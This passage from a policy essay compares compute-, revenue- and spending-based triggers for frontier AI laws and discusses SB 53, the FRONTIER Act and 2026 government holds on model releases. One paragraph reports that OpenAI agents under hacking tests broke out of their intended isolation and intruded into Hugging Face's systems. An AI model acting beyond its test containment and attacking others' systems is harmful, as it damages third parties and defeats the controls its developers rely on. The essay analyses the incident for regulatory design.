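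In July 2025, the developer Anthropic suggested a transparency law for companies with, for example, about $100 million in yearly revenue or $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending. This trigger was close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's, and the law would mainly have required companies to publish a safety framework. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a plan for federal legislation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan combines thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in yearly training spending. It would have the regulator replace the compute test with a test of ability once a workable one exists.

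None of these federal plans is law. The accord that six technology chief executives signed with President Trump in September is voluntary and mostly covers internal and external safety audits, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry.

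The laws that passed in California and New York still use the model to determine which developers are covered, but they use the company's size, measured by revenue, to determine which of them carry the heavier duties. Most of those duties concern how a developer runs its business. This is close to the mixed design that Ball and Ramakrishnan called a sensible intermediate step, although they had in mind a company's spending, which is a better measure of frontier research than revenue.

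### Two events in the summer of 2026

In June 2026, the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. The group called this a de facto licensing scheme and later complained that officials were blocking releases based on unspecified criteria.

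This is evidence that the model remains a useful target in an emergency. An official who fears what one model can do wants to stop that model, and an order against the whole company would also have affected its other products. It is poor evidence for a compute threshold, because nobody outside the government knows whether compute played any part. The FRONTIER Act would keep this kind of power but make officials give written reasons and let the developer challenge them.

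The following month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

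A rule that applied only when a developer released a model would not have helped here, because the harm came from the developer's own testing. A test of one agent might not have revealed what hundreds would do together. It would have been more useful to require the company to secure its tests, monitor them closely and be able to stop them quickly. The agents' ability also mattered, since weaker models in the same badly secured test would probably have done less damage.

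Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety is not a property of a model fits what happened in July better than what happened in June. The July events show that the duties need to cover what a developer does internally, but they don't favour a company trigger over a model trigger, because OpenAI is large enough to come under either. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both try to cover internal conduct, even though a model's compute determines which developers they apply to.

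### Testing the triggers against each other

The dispute over triggers is partly about facts that nobody has collected. Suppose independent testers examined 200 recent models from large and small developers and found 20 that gave real help with a cyberattack. Suppose also that a compute threshold would have covered 40 models, including 15 of those 20, while a spending test would have covered 60, including 18 of the 20.

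The spending test would have missed two dangerous models where the compute threshold missed five, but it would have covered 42 harmless ones instead of 25. If being covered meant filing a short report, the spending test would be better. If it meant months of delay, the compute threshold might be better. So there may be no single best trigger, and a law with several levels of duty could sensibly use a different trigger for each level.

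The testers would have to give each model the same amount of inference compute, then repeat the tests with much more. They would also need to test groups of agents and retest small models after distillation. For the companies, they would need audited figures for AI research spending and an agreed count of training compute, and most developers publish neither.

Incident records could show which duties matter. For each serious incident, an investigator could ask whether testing the model would have predicted it, whether better security or supervision at the company would have prevented it, or whether only the user could have prevented it. If most cases were like the one at Hugging Face, they would support Ball and Ramakrishnan's emphasis on the company. If most involved a released model with an ability its developer had missed, they would strengthen the older case for testing models. From 2027,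 SB 53 requires California's emergency services office to publish an annual anonymised summary of the incidents that developers report to it.
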